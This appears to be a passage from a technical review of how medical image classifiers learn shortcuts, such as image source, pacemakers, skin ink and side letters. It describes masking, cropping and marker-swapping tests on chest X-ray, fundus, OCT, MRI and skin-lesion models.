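| NIH and COVID-19 | 0.928 | 0.921 |
| CheXpert and COVID-19 | 0.987 | 0.957 |
| Children's and COVID-19 | 0.993 | 0.974 |

The AUCs for the COVID-19 repository make the network look a little better than it was. With the larger square, it assigned only 88 of the 144 COVID-19 images to the right dataset when choosing among all four.

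The network predicted which dataset each image came from and never received a diagnosis. The experiment shows that the usual test couldn't have caught a COVID-19 detector that relied on the source of the image. It doesn't show that any published detector did so, or that the edge of an X-ray contains signs of COVID-19. If every COVID-19 image comes from the repository and every other image from the NIH, then the source and the diagnosis are the same label. A network that separates these sources with an AUC of 0.928 would appear to detect COVID-19 with the same AUC, without seeing most of the lungs. With these sources, the source always reveals the diagnosis, whereas in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, knowing the hospital only improved the odds of guessing it.

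Maguolo and Nanni describe one detector that reached 98% accuracy on 50 COVID-19 images from the repository and 50 healthy ones from the Kaggle collection. The Kaggle collection consists of children's X-rays, so the detector may have learned to tell adults from children.

They also tried a stricter test, in which a network had to separate COVID-19 images from those in a dataset left out of its training. The AUC was 0.68 when the left-out dataset was NIH, 0.62 for CheXpert and 0.36 for the children's X-rays. An AUC of 0.36 means the network usually rated a child's X-ray as more likely to be COVID-19 than a real COVID-19 case. It had probably learned to recognize NIH and CheXpert films and treated anything else as COVID-19.

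Training on the lungs alone only partly keeps a model from using clues to where an X-ray came from. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) trained networks to name the source of an X-ray, first from the full image and then from the lungs alone. The F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of answers that were right and is 1 at best, fell from 0.93 to 0.78, so the networks could still often identify the source from the lungs. For one large dataset, the score from the lungs alone was 0.91.

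### COVID-19 with and without the lungs

In *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the diagnosis itself, sorting X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. One design was 91.0% accurate on whole images, 89.0% on the lungs alone and 90.3% with the lungs removed. These figures weight the three groups equally, so always giving the same answer would have scored about 33%. With the lungs removed, the network found 94% of the COVID-19 cases, compared with 87% on whole images. But the COVID-19 images came from different sources from the other images, so the network may have been recognising the source again.

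Hardy-Werbin, Maiques and colleagues (2023), in *MultiCOVID*, avoided some of this problem by taking all their images from one hospital group in Barcelona. Their networks had to distinguish COVID-19, heart failure, other pneumonia and healthy people. Accuracy was between 67% and 74% whether the networks received the whole image, only the lungs or everything except the lungs. These figures are hard to interpret because 69% of all the samples in the study came from healthy people. Unless the team balanced the groups for this test, a network that always predicted "healthy" would have been about as accurate. The COVID-19 images were also from 2020 and the others from 2019 or earlier, so the networks could still have used changes in equipment or care to identify COVID-19.

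The Barcelona study illustrates why information outside the lungs isn't always a shortcut. An enlarged heart is a real sign of heart failure, and removing only the lungs leaves the heart partly visible. Oxygen tubes and intravenous lines, which reflect the patient's care, are also visible. A good score with the lungs removed could come from the heart or from the tubes and lines.

Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, trained ten models on 20,515 X-rays from British hospitals. They retrained the best three on images cropped to a rectangle around the lungs. Cropping did not improve detection at a separate hospital in Leeds, where the best model's AUC went from 0.78 to 0.77. Two of the three did slightly better on Spanish images. Among patients with other kinds of pneumonia, cropping raised the best model's error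 rate from 0.40 to 0.51.

A lower score after cropping could be good news if the model lost a shortcut. Harkness and colleagues suggest this explanation because the crop removed written labels at the edge of the film. However, the cropped images still contained the heart, the bones and any tubes crossing the chest, so a model given those images could still use them.

### When the mask itself carries the label

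Blacking out an organ along its outline leaves a hole in the shape of the organ, and a new network can learn from that shape. Sadre and colleagues guarded against this by covering the lungs with boxes, and accuracy fell from 90.3% to 84.7%, so the outline of the lungs may have been helping. But the boxes also covered tissue around the lungs, which could explain the drop just as well.

The skin images provide a cleaner comparison. Bissoto and colleagues retrained their networks after replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of all the training images, so that every picture had the same background. With the lesion also covered, the only thing that differed between pictures was the black shape. These are the AUCs on ISIC:

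| Black shape | Real background | Same background in every image |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette of the lesion | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Rectangle over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Rectangle over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

A bare silhouette was almost as informative as a silhouette surrounded by real skin. Using the silhouette may be legitimate, since melanomas tend to be larger than harmless growths and have more irregular borders. But the images have no common scale, so a lesion's size in pixels also depends on how the picture was taken. Even the largest rectangle predicted the diagnosis slightly. Its centre revealed the lesion's position, and it grew further if the lesion was too big to fit. Part of the 0.711 that first seemed to come from the surrounding skin could therefore have come from the cover.

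In some images, a region's outline holds nearly all the information in the region. *Comparison of retinal regions-of-interest imaged by OCT* (Jesus, Thee and colleagues, 2023) studied intermediate age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to make a cross-section of the retina. In these patients it shows drusen, fatty deposits that push up a thin layer near the back of the retina. One network was trained on the band of tissue where drusen form, with everything else blacked out, and reached an AUC of 0.943. Another was given only the mask of that band, a white shape on a black background, and reached 0.932.

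The difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.18$), but the 1,585 test scans came from only about 38 people, so any such comparison is uncertain. The band's shape is a real sign of the disease here, because drusen change its thickness. Blacking out the band along its edges would not remove that sign, because the hole would have exactly the same shape and a new network could probably learn the diagnosis from it.

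Before training a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, researchers often use software to cut away the skull and keep only the brain. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, trained networks on 1,980 scans, half of them from patients. Accuracy was 71.1% with the skull and 81.6% without it. They then converted the stripped scans to pure black and white, which removed the shades of grey within the tissue, and accuracy stayed between 78.1% and 81.6%. Heatmaps highlighted the edge of the brain.

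Tinauer and colleagues call this a shortcut because cutting away the skull creates that edge. That label is debatable, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and doctors use brain volume in diagnosis, so the shape of a shrunken brain is partly a real sign. Networks can also learn from shape without the stripping, since black-and-white images of the whole head reached 78.0% at one brightness setting. But the cut can add false information. *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* warns that stripping software can be biased by the group of patients it is used on. If the software cuts differently in patients and healthy people, its mistakes will help to predict the diagnosis.

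A tester can measure this problem by training another network on the masks alone and reporting its AUC beside the others. Covering the same area in every image, as Maguolo and Nanni did with their central square, avoids most of the problem. But the area must be large enough for the biggest lesion, so it hides more of the surroundings.

### Glaucoma without the optic disc

Results are hardest to interpret when the surroundings could plausibly show the disease. In *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, Hemelings and colleagues (2021) trained networks on retinal photographs with the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, removed. The networks still detected glaucoma, although doctors examine the disc closely because the disease damages this nerve.

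A good medical explanation is that the networks detected thinning in the layer of nerve fibres that run across the retina to the disc. The layer thins as the fibres die, and the loss can appear in a photograph as a dark band. If the networks detected this, they used real evidence, and the region of interest should include more than the disc. But the retraining test would give the same result if glaucoma patients were older, had blurrier photographs or had visited a clinic with a different camera.

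Several further tests could help to decide between these explanations:

| Test of the network trained without the disc | If it detects nerve damage | If it detects the camera, clinic or age |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the two eyes of people with worse damage in one eye | The worse eye scores higher | Both eyes score about the same |
| Choose patients with damage in only the upper or lower half of the retina | The damaged half gives the higher score | The two halves give similar scores |
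| Measure the fibre layer with OCT in patients of similar age | Thinner layers go with higher scores | Thickness makes little difference |
| Use photographs from another clinic and camera | The AUC mostly holds up | The AUC falls, unless the clinics share the shortcut |

Comparing a person's two eyes is especially useful because they share the same age and medical history, and usually the same clinic and camera. The tester would still need to check that the worse eye's photograph wasn't simply blurrier.

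The OCT study raises a third possibility, that disease in one place changes how another place looks. Jesus and colleagues also trained networks on the choroid, a layer of blood vessels beneath the retina where doctors see no clear change at this stage of macular degeneration. The AUC was 0.884 when they blacked out everything else and 0.915 when they flattened the retina's curve and cropped the choroid to a strip of fixed height. An outline left by the mask is therefore unlikely to explain the networks' performance.

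The disease may alter the choroid itself, as some earlier studies suggest. But light has to pass through the retina to reach the choroid, and drusen affect how much gets through, so the network may instead have been detecting their shadows. The disease causes these shadows, so using them isn't a shortcut in the same sense as using a hospital's marker, but they don't show that the choroid is diseased.

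The dataset can help investigate this because some of the patients' scans pass through parts of the eye with no visible drusen. If the network fails on those scans, shadows are the likely explanation. If it still recognises them, the choroid may be different, or the network may be using something else that the patients' scans have in common. Comparing a diseased eye with the same person's healthy eye would help distinguish between these two explanations, but would require new data, because the healthy volunteers in this study had no macular degeneration in either eye.

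## Masking the input of a finished model

Hemelings and colleagues tested glaucoma networks trained on photographs without an optic disc. In test-time masking, the tester instead takes a finished model that was trained on whole photographs and hides part of its input, leaving the model unchanged. This works like targeted occlusion, except that the tester usually hides a whole organ in every test image and reports the AUC on the masked images.

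The AUC on masked images shows whether the model can still separate sick patients from healthy ones using the visible part of the image, but it doesn't measure reliance. If hiding the lungs lowers every patient's score by 0.3, the reliance is 0.3, but the AUC doesn't change because the patients stay in the same order.

### Training images against test images

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, ran retraining tests and test-time masking side by side. They made five versions of each image. One was the whole image. Two kept only the region of interest, cut out along either its exact outline or a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around it. The other two removed the region, again along the outline or the box. The team trained separate networks on each version and tested them on all five, which gives a grid of 25 results. With the outline and box versions grouped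 together, the grid answers these questions:

| Trained on | Tested on whole images | Tested on the region only | Tested with the region removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | How accurate is the model normally? | Can the finished model diagnose from the region alone? | Can the finished model diagnose without the region? |
| Region only | Does what the network learned still work when the surroundings return? | What information does the region hold? | Do the surroundings contain cues like those in the region? |
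| Region removed | Does what the network learned still work when the region returns? | Does the region contain cues like those in the surroundings? | What information do the surroundings hold? |

Developers normally train on whole images, so test-time masking belongs in the first row. Retraining tests belong on the diagonal, where the training and test images match.

The choice between an outline and a box matters for both tests. A box hides the organ's shape, which can reveal the diagnosis, but it also removes more of the surrounding image. On a chest X-ray, the heart lies between the lungs, so it stays visible if the tester removes the lungs along their outlines but largely disappears if the tester uses a box.

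If a model trained on whole images still has a high AUC when the region is masked, something outside the region must be affecting its scores. The effect could be weaker on whole images, since a model might respond strongly to a tube when the lungs are masked but only slightly when they are visible.

### Chest X-rays with and without the lungs

Sourget and colleagues used PadChest, a collection of X-rays from a hospital in Alicante, Spain. They kept 93,203 images that were not side views and had usable lung masks, and set aside a fifth for testing. They took DenseNet-121, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs, and retrained only its last layers. For each version of the images, they trained five networks and averaged the results. The networks had to detect an enlarged heart, pneumonia, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), pneumothorax and effusion (fluid between the lung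 and the chest wall).

When the training and test images matched, every version worked. AUCs for effusion ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. The lowest AUC for any finding was 0.74, for pneumonia when a box covering much of the film hid both lungs.

Some of this could come from the networks recognising what kind of patient was on the film. To check, the team trained a simple statistical model on only the patient's birth year, sex and the view. Its AUCs were 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.70 for pneumothorax, 0.71 for atelectasis, 0.72 for effusion and 0.77 for an enlarged heart. The image networks did better even without the lungs, so they were probably using more than age, sex and view. However, a more flexible model might have predicted a little better from the same three facts.

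The networks trained on whole X-rays did better on all five findings with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible. When the images were cropped to the outlines of the lungs, the AUCs for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia were close to 0.5 or below it. Cropping to a box instead, which brought back the heart and the edges of the lungs, raised the AUCs considerably.

A separate test on MIMIC-CXR, a large American collection, found the same pattern. In *Chest X-ray segmentation images based on MIMIC-CXR*, a model had an average AUC of 0.715 over 14 findings on the parts of the X-ray outside the lungs and 0.62 on the lungs alone. These are the AUCs for six of the findings:

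| Finding | Lungs removed | Lungs only |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 0.849 | 0.625 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.807 | 0.550 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 0.784 | 0.728 |
| Atelectasis | 0.745 | 0.595 |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) | 0.678 | 0.674 |

The gap is largest for pneumothorax and effusion, where air or fluid collects around the lung, and close to zero for consolidation, which occurs inside the lung. A shortcut such as a chest drain could explain the pneumothorax figures, but so could a mask that follows the edge of the collapsed lung and leaves the trapped air visible.

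Sourget and colleagues then widened the lung masks in steps and retested the networks trained on whole X-rays. At a dilation factor of 300, the mask covered all of one example X-ray. With the lungs removed, the AUC for most findings fell furthest at a factor of 100 or more, when little of the image was left. For pneumonia, it stayed above 0.5 until the image was completely black. With only the lungs visible, the AUCs did not come close to those on whole X-rays until the factor reached 50. The networks therefore seem to have used the tissue next to the lungs, and sometimes the border of the image.

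The pneumothorax results deserve less weight than the others. In a similar selection from PadChest, Pedersen and colleagues counted only 82 pneumothorax cases among 21,770 test images, or 0.4%.

### Whether the lungs alone are too unfamiliar

The networks' poor scores on the lungs alone may have little to do with the evidence they normally use. The networks had never trained on either kind of masked image, and an X-ray showing only the lungs on a black field looks less like an ordinary X-ray than one with the lungs removed. Missingness bias could therefore have lowered the scores more on the lungs-only images.

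Sourget and colleagues' own figures support part of this objection. They compared the embeddings that a network trained on whole X-rays produced for whole and masked films, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction:

| Version of the X-ray | Average similarity to the whole film |
|---|---|
| Lungs removed along their outlines | 0.90 |
| Only the box around the lungs | 0.89 |
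| Box around the lungs removed | 0.83 |
| Only the lungs, cut along their outlines | 0.76 |

The networks did worst on the version that looked least like a whole film, so comparing lungs removed with lungs only, both along the outline, is unfair. Comparing the lungs removed along their outlines (0.90) with the box around the lungs (0.89) would be fairer, but both of those images contain the heart, so the networks could be relying on it in either case.

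However, embedding similarity isn't a reliable measure of how much masking disturbs the model. Images that share more pixels tend to have more similar embeddings, whether or not those pixels matter to the diagnosis. On photographs of the eye, removing the optic disc left the similarity at 0.97, while keeping only the disc reduced it to 0.69. Sourget and colleagues note that the similarities didn't follow the same pattern as the AUCs, and they advise against relying on similarity alone.

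The widening curve for the lungs alone can't settle the question either, because adding a band of tissue both gives the network more evidence and makes the image more normal. Either change could explain the recovery at a factor of 50. The curve for the lungs removed is more useful. Each widening makes the image stranger and removes more of the chest, yet the AUC held up until most of the film was gone. An erratic response to strange images should mix up sick and healthy patients rather than keep ranking them correctly.

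The objection therefore weakens the claim that the networks ignored the lungs, but not the claim that they used something else. In the grid, networks trained on the lungs alone had good AUCs, so those images do contain predictive information, although some of it may be in the outline. The networks trained on whole films may not have learned to use this information, or the black surroundings may have prevented them from using it. Testing the same networks with a less disruptive fill would help to separate these explanations.

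### COVID-19 classifiers with the lungs covered

Comparing a box over the lungs with a box placed elsewhere gives some idea of how much the box itself affects the results. Haynes, Johnston and Elyan (2024) made this comparison with six COVID-19 classifiers in *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery*. They trained or fine-tuned all six on unmasked X-rays and covered the lungs only at test time.

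Their main dataset had 184 COVID-19 images, gathered from websites and publications, and 5,000 other images from one American hospital. The team placed a black box over the lungs by hand and, as a control, a black box over a random part of the X-ray. They also tested the classifiers on unmasked X-rays from three outside datasets. The last column below gives the average AUC across those three datasets. "Photographs" and "chest X-rays" refer to the images the network was trained on before it was trained on COVID-19.

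| Classifier | Unmasked | Random box | Lungs covered | Outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.842 | 0.538 |
| Deep-COVID (photographs) | 0.989 | 0.982 | 0.910 | 0.646 |
| DenseNet-121 (photographs) | 0.946 | 0.917 | 0.877 | 0.619 |
| Small four-layer network | 0.840 | 0.781 | 0.761 | 0.555 |
| DenseNet-121 (chest X-rays, including COVID-19) | 0.881 | 0.864 | 0.614 | 0.793 |
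| DenseNet-121 (chest X-rays) | 0.629 | 0.597 | 0.453 | 0.726 |

Four of the classifiers still detected COVID-19 with an AUC of at least 0.76 when a black box covered the lungs. They probably recognised where the images came from. The COVID-19 images were up to 3,500 pixels wide or high, while the others never exceeded 500, and a difference in sharpness remains visible outside the box. The two networks first trained on chest X-rays lost most of their ability to detect COVID-19 when the lungs were covered, and they performed best on the outside datasets.

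Haynes and colleagues conclude that pre-training on chest X-rays discourages shortcuts. That is plausible, but six classifiers are a small sample, and one of the two successful networks had already trained on more than 3,000 other COVID-19 images. The other had an AUC of only 0.629 on unmasked films, which left little room for masking to reduce its performance.

The table also shows why a tester should report the remaining AUC as well as the drop. With the lungs covered, AUC was lower than with the random box by 0.157 for DarkCovidNet and by 0.040 for the DenseNet-121 trained on photographs. The larger drop suggests that DarkCovidNet relied more on the lungs, but it still had an AUC of 0.842 without them and was barely better than chance on the outside datasets. Haynes and colleagues argue from the drop of 0.040 that the DenseNet-121 used almost nothing inside the lungs. That conclusion is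 too strong, because a network that uses two sources of evidence that agree can lose little AUC when one is removed.

These classifiers date from the pandemic and are now obsolete. The test misses any shortcut inside the lungs, and a large box may cover a marker the tester wanted to leave visible.

Sourget and colleagues tried outside data too, and their results are harder to interpret. They tested each set of networks on whole X-rays from the NIH:

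| Trained on | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Effusion | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole X-rays | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Lungs removed, outline | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Lungs removed, box | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Lungs only, outline | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Lungs only, box | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The networks trained without the lungs performed close to chance, as expected if they had learned shortcuts specific to the Spanish hospital. But the networks trained only on the lungs did about as badly. All the networks trained on masked images were tested on unmasked images from a new hospital, and either change could have caused the failure.

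### The right region and the wrong feature

On photographs of the eye, the same experiment at first looks reassuring. Sourget and colleagues used Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 photographs from three cameras, and trained networks to detect glaucoma. To diagnose it, doctors compare the optic disc with the cup, a hollow in its centre that grows as the nerve dies. These are the AUCs when the training and test images matched:

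| Version of the photograph | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, cut along its outline | 0.78 |
| Only the box around the disc | 0.64 |
| Disc removed along its outline | 0.58 |
| Box around the disc removed | 0.44 |

The networks seemed to depend on the disc, the region that doctors examine, because they did well with only the disc and were close to chance without it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even on whole photographs the AUC was only 0.68. On a second collection, the AUC was 0.65 for the networks trained on whole photographs and between 0.49 and 0.53 for the other networks.

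The disc alone gave a better result than the whole photograph, and a box around the disc gave a worse one, which is also odd. The exact outline shows the size of the disc more precisely than a box does, but disc size by itself is not a sign of glaucoma. Doctors judge by the size of the cup relative to the disc, and a large healthy disc can have a large cup.

Sourget and colleagues tested whether mask size mattered by widening the masks for one group of patients and leaving the other group's unchanged. When they widened the glaucoma patients' masks, the networks trained on the disc alone received a slightly larger patch of eye for those patients. The AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest widening, a factor of 5, and stayed there up to a factor of 500. For networks trained with the disc removed, a larger hole in the glaucoma photographs also raised the AUC, up to a factor of 150.

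The team had not changed the disc or the cup in any photograph, so the evidence of glaucoma was the same as before. The networks got the perfect score by responding to the size of the patch, or perhaps to the ring of retina that widening the mask had exposed. Either way, they used the correct region but the wrong feature of it. Doctors can make a similar mistake, since they are more likely to call small discs healthy and large ones diseased. Disc size also varies between populations, so a network that relies on size could do worse for some groups of patients.

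The experiment used networks trained on masked photographs, in which the edge of the mask marks the size of the disc very clearly. A network trained on whole photographs may rely less on disc size. A tester could check by enlarging the disc and cup together, which should leave the score unchanged, and then enlarging only the cup, which should raise it. Masking can't separate the effects of disc size and cup size because it hides both at once.

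A region of interest can also contain a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues made heatmaps by covering parts of an X-ray in many combinations. For an enlarged heart, the heatmaps highlighted both the heart and a pacemaker. Many people with an enlarged heart have a pacemaker, but the device isn't evidence of the heart's size. If the pacemaker lies within the mask, removing everything outside the region leaves the shortcut in the image.

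### Radiologists reading masked images

As in the Barcelona study, a good AUC with the lungs masked may come from legitimate evidence in the rest of the film. Besides the heart, the film may still show fluid from an effusion, which collects outside the lung. A lung mask also usually leaves the lung tissue behind the heart and diaphragm uncovered, because it stops at their edges. A human reader can help show how much of this evidence remains after masking.

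Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 X-rays, three for each combination of finding and masking. The 30 X-rays with the lungs removed contained 35 cases of the five findings, because some patients had more than one. The resident found two of the 35. Both were on X-rays with the lungs removed along their outlines, and one was an enlarged heart, which was still in view.

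This makes it less likely that the networks were using ordinary medical signs outside the lungs. It doesn't rule that out, because a network trained on tens of thousands of films may detect real signs that a doctor would miss. The resident also had a harder task than usual, with neither the patient's history nor the view, and noted on one film that the diagnosis depended heavily on the view. The films were not a random sample, because the team chose them by the network's scores (one high, one middling and one low for each combination).

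In a larger and more recent experiment, the readers did much better, because the masks hid less. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked finished models yes-or-no questions about 452 X-rays on which radiologists had marked the finding. The team blacked out one marked region and counted how many correct answers changed. They then moved the box to a far corner or to a matching position, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest. Three of the models were vision-language models, and the fourth was a simple classifier built on RAD-DINO, an image network for chest X-rays. These are the percentages of correct answers that changed:

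| Model | Marked region covered | Box in far corner | Box at matching position |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 3.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 9.8 | 13.5 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

Covering the finding changed more answers than covering another area of the same size, but even MedGemma kept about two thirds of its correct answers. *MedLVR* (2026) and *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) use a similar design, in which the control is a randomly placed mask of equal area.

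An answer that stays the same after masking isn't necessarily a sign that the model used a shortcut. Two radiologists read 100 of the same masked X-rays and also kept most of their correct answers. One changed 38.4% of those answers and the other 13.3%, compared with 20.5% to 27.7% for the three vision-language models. The radiologists must often have found enough evidence outside the masked box, and a model could have done the same. The radiologists may also have had a hint, because only patients with the finding had a marked region to cover. A radiologist who noticed this could have answered "yes" to every masked X-ray.

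Counting changed answers also understates reliance, because a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.60 doesn't cross the cut-off. The RAD-DINO classifier's average confidence was 68.7% in the answers that changed and 91.2% in those that didn't. The classifier may appear not to rely on the marked region partly because most of its scores started far from the cut-off. Comparing probabilities is better if the tester can obtain them.

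### Errors in the masks

All of these tests depend on the mask being in the right place. Sourget and colleagues took their lung masks from CheXmask, a public collection of software-generated masks. No one had drawn the true outlines, so CheXmask includes only an estimate of each mask's Dice score, which measures its overlap with the real lungs and is 1 for a perfect match. The team followed the advice to discard masks with an estimate of 0.7 or less. If a mask and the real lungs have the same area, a Dice score of 0.7 means that the mask misses 30% of the lungs and covers an equal area of something else. Among the films they gave the resident, the team found one whose mask extended beyond the chest.

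The cut-off removes few masks. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital* (2026), 98.8% of the CheXmask masks for 21,834 NIH films passed. The team that made the MIMIC-CXR masks inspected its software's output and found misplaced lung landmarks in more than 70% of the images. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different software and different standards, but they show that a pass rate is a poor measure of mask quality.

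Mask errors are especially harmful when they depend on the disease. Haynes and colleagues warn that software may fail to find the lungs on films with extensive disease. Healthy lungs are dark on an X-ray, while pneumonia and fluid are white, so software may leave the white areas out of the mask. The diseased tissue then stays visible when the tester removes the lungs and disappears when the tester keeps only the lungs. This alone could make a sound model do better on images without the lungs than on images of only the lungs. In Sourget and colleagues' experiment, the widening curves make this unlikely to explain the whole result, since moderately widening the mask should have covered any diseased tissue just outside it.

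Masks drawn by experts can be inaccurate too. Two radiologists working with Lotfinia and colleagues checked 120 boxes that other radiologists had drawn. One judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did. All the boxes for an enlarged heart were accurate, but almost none of those for fluid spread through the lungs were, because a single rectangle can't capture a finding with no clear edge.

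A larger mask avoids some of these errors. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital* draws one outline around the lungs and heart together and widens it slightly. In three datasets, this region contained on average 96.3% to 99.0% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal. If a model still detects disease after a tester removes the region, it is probably not relying on ordinary signs of disease. Keeping only this region is a weaker test of whether the model uses the right evidence, because the region also contains most of the drains, wires and pacemakers.

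## Removing and adding markers, borders and devices

A mask drawn around the chest can't separate a chest drain from the lung beneath it. To find out whether a model relies on the drain, a tester has to change the drain without changing the lung. The drain is a marker, which is anything in the image that comes from acquisition or care rather than the disease, such as side letters, text, ink, rulers and tubes. A tester can remove a marker from images that have it or add it to images that don't, and these two edits often give different results.

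### How markers come to predict disease

Some markers, such as side letters, printed text, black borders and the view, enter the image when staff take or store it. They usually predict a disease only because of how the dataset was assembled, so the link can disappear or reverse at another hospital. Others, such as sharpness and contrast, affect the whole image, so a tester can't simply cover them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that both differed between the COVID-19 films and the others in COVIDx, an open collection of chest X-rays. It found neither difference in three collections curated by medical professionals.

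Ink or a ruler in a skin photograph often means that a doctor was already worried. For example, a surgeon may draw around a suspicious mole before cutting it out. A model that relies on the ink is partly detecting signs of the doctor's suspicion, so it adds little information about marked moles and can't use the ink to assess unmarked ones.

Chest drains and pacemakers are hard to judge because they are there as a result of treatment. A model could sensibly use a drain to guess whether a patient had ever had a pneumothorax. But a model that needs the drain to detect a current pneumothorax can miss untreated patients, as Zech and colleagues warned. It may also keep reporting a pneumothorax after the lung has expanded again.

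These origins can overlap. Staff choose the view, for example, but they often choose it because the patient is too ill to stand.

### What removal and addition measure

A tester can remove a marker by covering it, inpainting over it or cropping it off. The tester can add one by pasting it in from another image or by putting a real one in front of the camera. Swapping the markers of two images removes one marker from each image and adds another.

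Let $x^{+}$ be an image that has the marker and $x^{-}$ one that doesn't. The two effects are

$$\text{removal} = f(x^{+}) - f(T_{\text{remove}}(x^{+})), \qquad \text{addition} = f(T_{\text{add}}(x^{-})) - f(x^{-}).$$

Removing a marker from images shows how much the model's present answers depend on it. Researchers can also add the marker to images that lack it to see how the model's answers would change, including for patients for whom the marker would point to the wrong diagnosis.

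Removing a marker and adding one can change the score by different amounts, even if the model gives the marker the same weight every time. Many classifiers add up the evidence as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and convert the total to a probability $p$. Suppose a marker adds 2 to the log-odds. If a patient's other evidence gives a probability of 0.95, the marker raises it to 0.993, so removing it lowers the score by only 0.04. If the other evidence gives 0.50, adding the marker raises the score to 0.88. A tester who removed the marker only from obvious cases would conclude that it hardly mattered. Removal can also have a small effect because the model relies on a second cue when the marker is gone.

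Removing a marker, border or device means filling the area it covered, and the fill can introduce errors. A pasted marker may hide part of the lesion, have a visible edge, or be an object the model has never seen.

### Ink on the skin, and what cropping did

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, avoided most of these problems by using real ink. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, first without any marking and then with the violet ink that surgeons use. A neural network approved as a medical device in Europe, trained on more than 120,000 images, scored both sets. The team also cropped the images by hand to remove the ink. These counts follow from their percentages:

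| Photographs | Melanomas detected, of 23 | Moles called melanoma, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped off | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms on the same moles. This is very direct evidence of reliance, because the lesions stayed the same and the images were not edited digitally, unlike in other tests that added purple dots to skin images. The AUC fell by only 0.047 because the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, leaving much of the ranking intact. A clinic using a fixed cut-off would have seen a much larger effect than the fall in AUC suggests.

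Winkler and colleagues think the network may have learned from training images in which melanomas were marked with ink more often than moles were. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show why the network relied on the ink. Blue and violet areas within a lesion can be a sign of melanoma, so the network might have mistaken the ink for pigment. The tested version dates from 2018, so a current product would need its own test.

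The cropped images are harder to interpret because cropping must have done more than remove the ink. If that had been its only effect, the false alarms should have gone back to about 17, but they fell to 3.

A network usually resizes every image to a fixed size. If a photograph 1,000 pixels wide contains a lesion 250 pixels wide, resizing the photograph to 224 pixels shrinks the lesion to 56 pixels. Cropping the photograph first to its central 500 pixels makes the resized lesion 112 pixels wide, with four times the area and more visible detail. Cropping also recentres the lesion and removes skin, hair and dark corners. Any of these changes could help a classifier. Mahbod and colleagues found that cropping and enlarging made up for the loss of the background.

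So the difference between 17 and 58 false alarms is a much better measure of reliance on ink than the drop from 58 to 3. A tester who has no ink-free photographs can apply the same crop to similar images that never had a marker and subtract the resulting change. Another option is to cover the margin without changing the scale.

### Side letters moved between X-rays

DeGrave and colleagues edited images to check what other methods had suggested. They trained networks on COVID-19 X-rays from the public online repository and other X-rays from the NIH, as the developers of many published detectors had done. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left/right markers, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

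The team then trained a generative model to redraw films without COVID-19 so that they resembled the COVID-19 films, and vice versa. The model changed the brightness of the lungs, but it often added or removed side letters and altered the borders too. The classifiers reliably assigned the redrawn films to the group they had been made to resemble. Because the generative model made these changes together, the test couldn't show which of them mattered.

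For that, the team edited single features. They took a pair of films, one from each group, and swapped their side letters. In another film without COVID-19, they moved the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the COVID-19 films. For comparison they made 1,000 edits with random patches of the same size. The last column follows from the published $p$-values:

| Edit | Change in log-odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
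|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 film receives the other film's letter | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Other film receives the COVID-19 film's letter | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

A change of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million. The random patches make it unlikely that the networks were just reacting to a pasted rectangle, but the comparison is imperfect because a side letter is brighter and sharper than most patches of a chest. Swapping letters between two films from the same source would be a stricter check, since the pasted letter would look similar but give no information about the source.

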